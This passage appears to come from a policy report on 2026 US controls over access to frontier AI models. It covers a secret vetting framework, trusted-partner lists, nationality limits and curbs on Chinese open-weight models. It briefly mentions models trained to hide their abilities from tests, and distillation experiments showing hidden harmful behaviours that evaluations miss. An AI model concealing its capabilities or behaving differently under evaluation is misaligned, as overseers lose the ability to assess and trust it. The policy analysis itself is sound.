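On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

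OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but limited it to a small group of customers at the government's request. O'Brien says the administration approved these customers. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

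### A voluntary framework that the public cannot read

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

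The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Small organisations like these could struggle to pass a company's own vetting.

Accounts differ on how the partner lists work. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was dictating who could use the latest models, including through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change to Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse. But *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the clearinghouse collects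 and ranks software flaws and coordinates repairs. That work doesn't require control over who uses a model, although it would give officials regular contact with the companies that do.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Companies were seeking "trusted partner" status without knowing how to get it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

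Secret rules can favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the rules. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

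There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train models to hide what they can do and attackers could learn which abilities to look for. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners, the time limits or the appeals process. The satellite rules publicly set out all three tiers without revealing what the military fears from a particular image.

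The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. It warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. It accepts that presidents may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow developers to challenge restrictions in court.

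Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. A developer can therefore refuse to take part in principle, but every developer has seen the government take Fable off the market in one evening. The old encryption case suggests that a licensing system could also be challenged on free-speech grounds. If judges treat a model's code or answers as protected speech, the system would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and court review.

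### What governments require in December 2026

| Subject | Published US requirement | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The June order contains none for AI users | Companies set their own checks for restricted versions |
| Nationality | The June directive has ended; the November rule covers chips and computing | Companies block some countries, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations until October |
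| Choice of vetted users | Voluntary cooperation under the June order | Officials help review applications for Anthropic's highest level of security access |

The unpublished framework could contain further conditions, so the middle column may be incomplete. A company applying for a restricted model should ask the provider in writing whether the government sees its application, whether officials can veto it, and what happens if its access ends during a project.

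China's 2023 rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. The EU's AI Act does not require providers to identify their users.

Limits based on nationality are hard to enforce against determined buyers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. Enforcement may be improving, because The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the November rule and American developers' own restrictions are putting pressure on Chinese AI companies.

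### Restricting the cheap end of the market

American officials disagree about whether cheap open models need special rules. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for limits on such models from China in a report announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

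The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as current users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to replace it.

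The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can run an open-weight model on American servers without sending any data to China, and replacing a model is usually easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. But the history of export encryption supports the chairmen's concern about removal, since weak keys stayed in software for 15 years after anyone needed them. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warns that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Distillation experiments have shown that a model can have a harmful behavior that filters and ability tests don't reveal. These experiments make the danger plausible for any developer's model, but they aren't evidence that the Chinese models in use behave this way.

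A ban could be expensive. The chairmen concluded in the report that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative with the price and performance that buyers want. In the earlier pricing example with 20 professionals, a $2 open-weight rival raised the customers' total gain from $400 to $2,200 a month. If that rival were Chinese and the customers all worked on federal contracts, a ban would cost them $1,800 a month. If they could switch to an equally good American open model that costs $4 to run, they would lose only $200 a month.

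The chairmen also recommend building an American alternative, and by September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. A restriction on federal contractors could start with the most sensitive work and expand as American models become good enough to replace the Chinese ones. Agencies would also have to test the replacements, because a model's country of origin doesn't show whether it resists hidden instructions.
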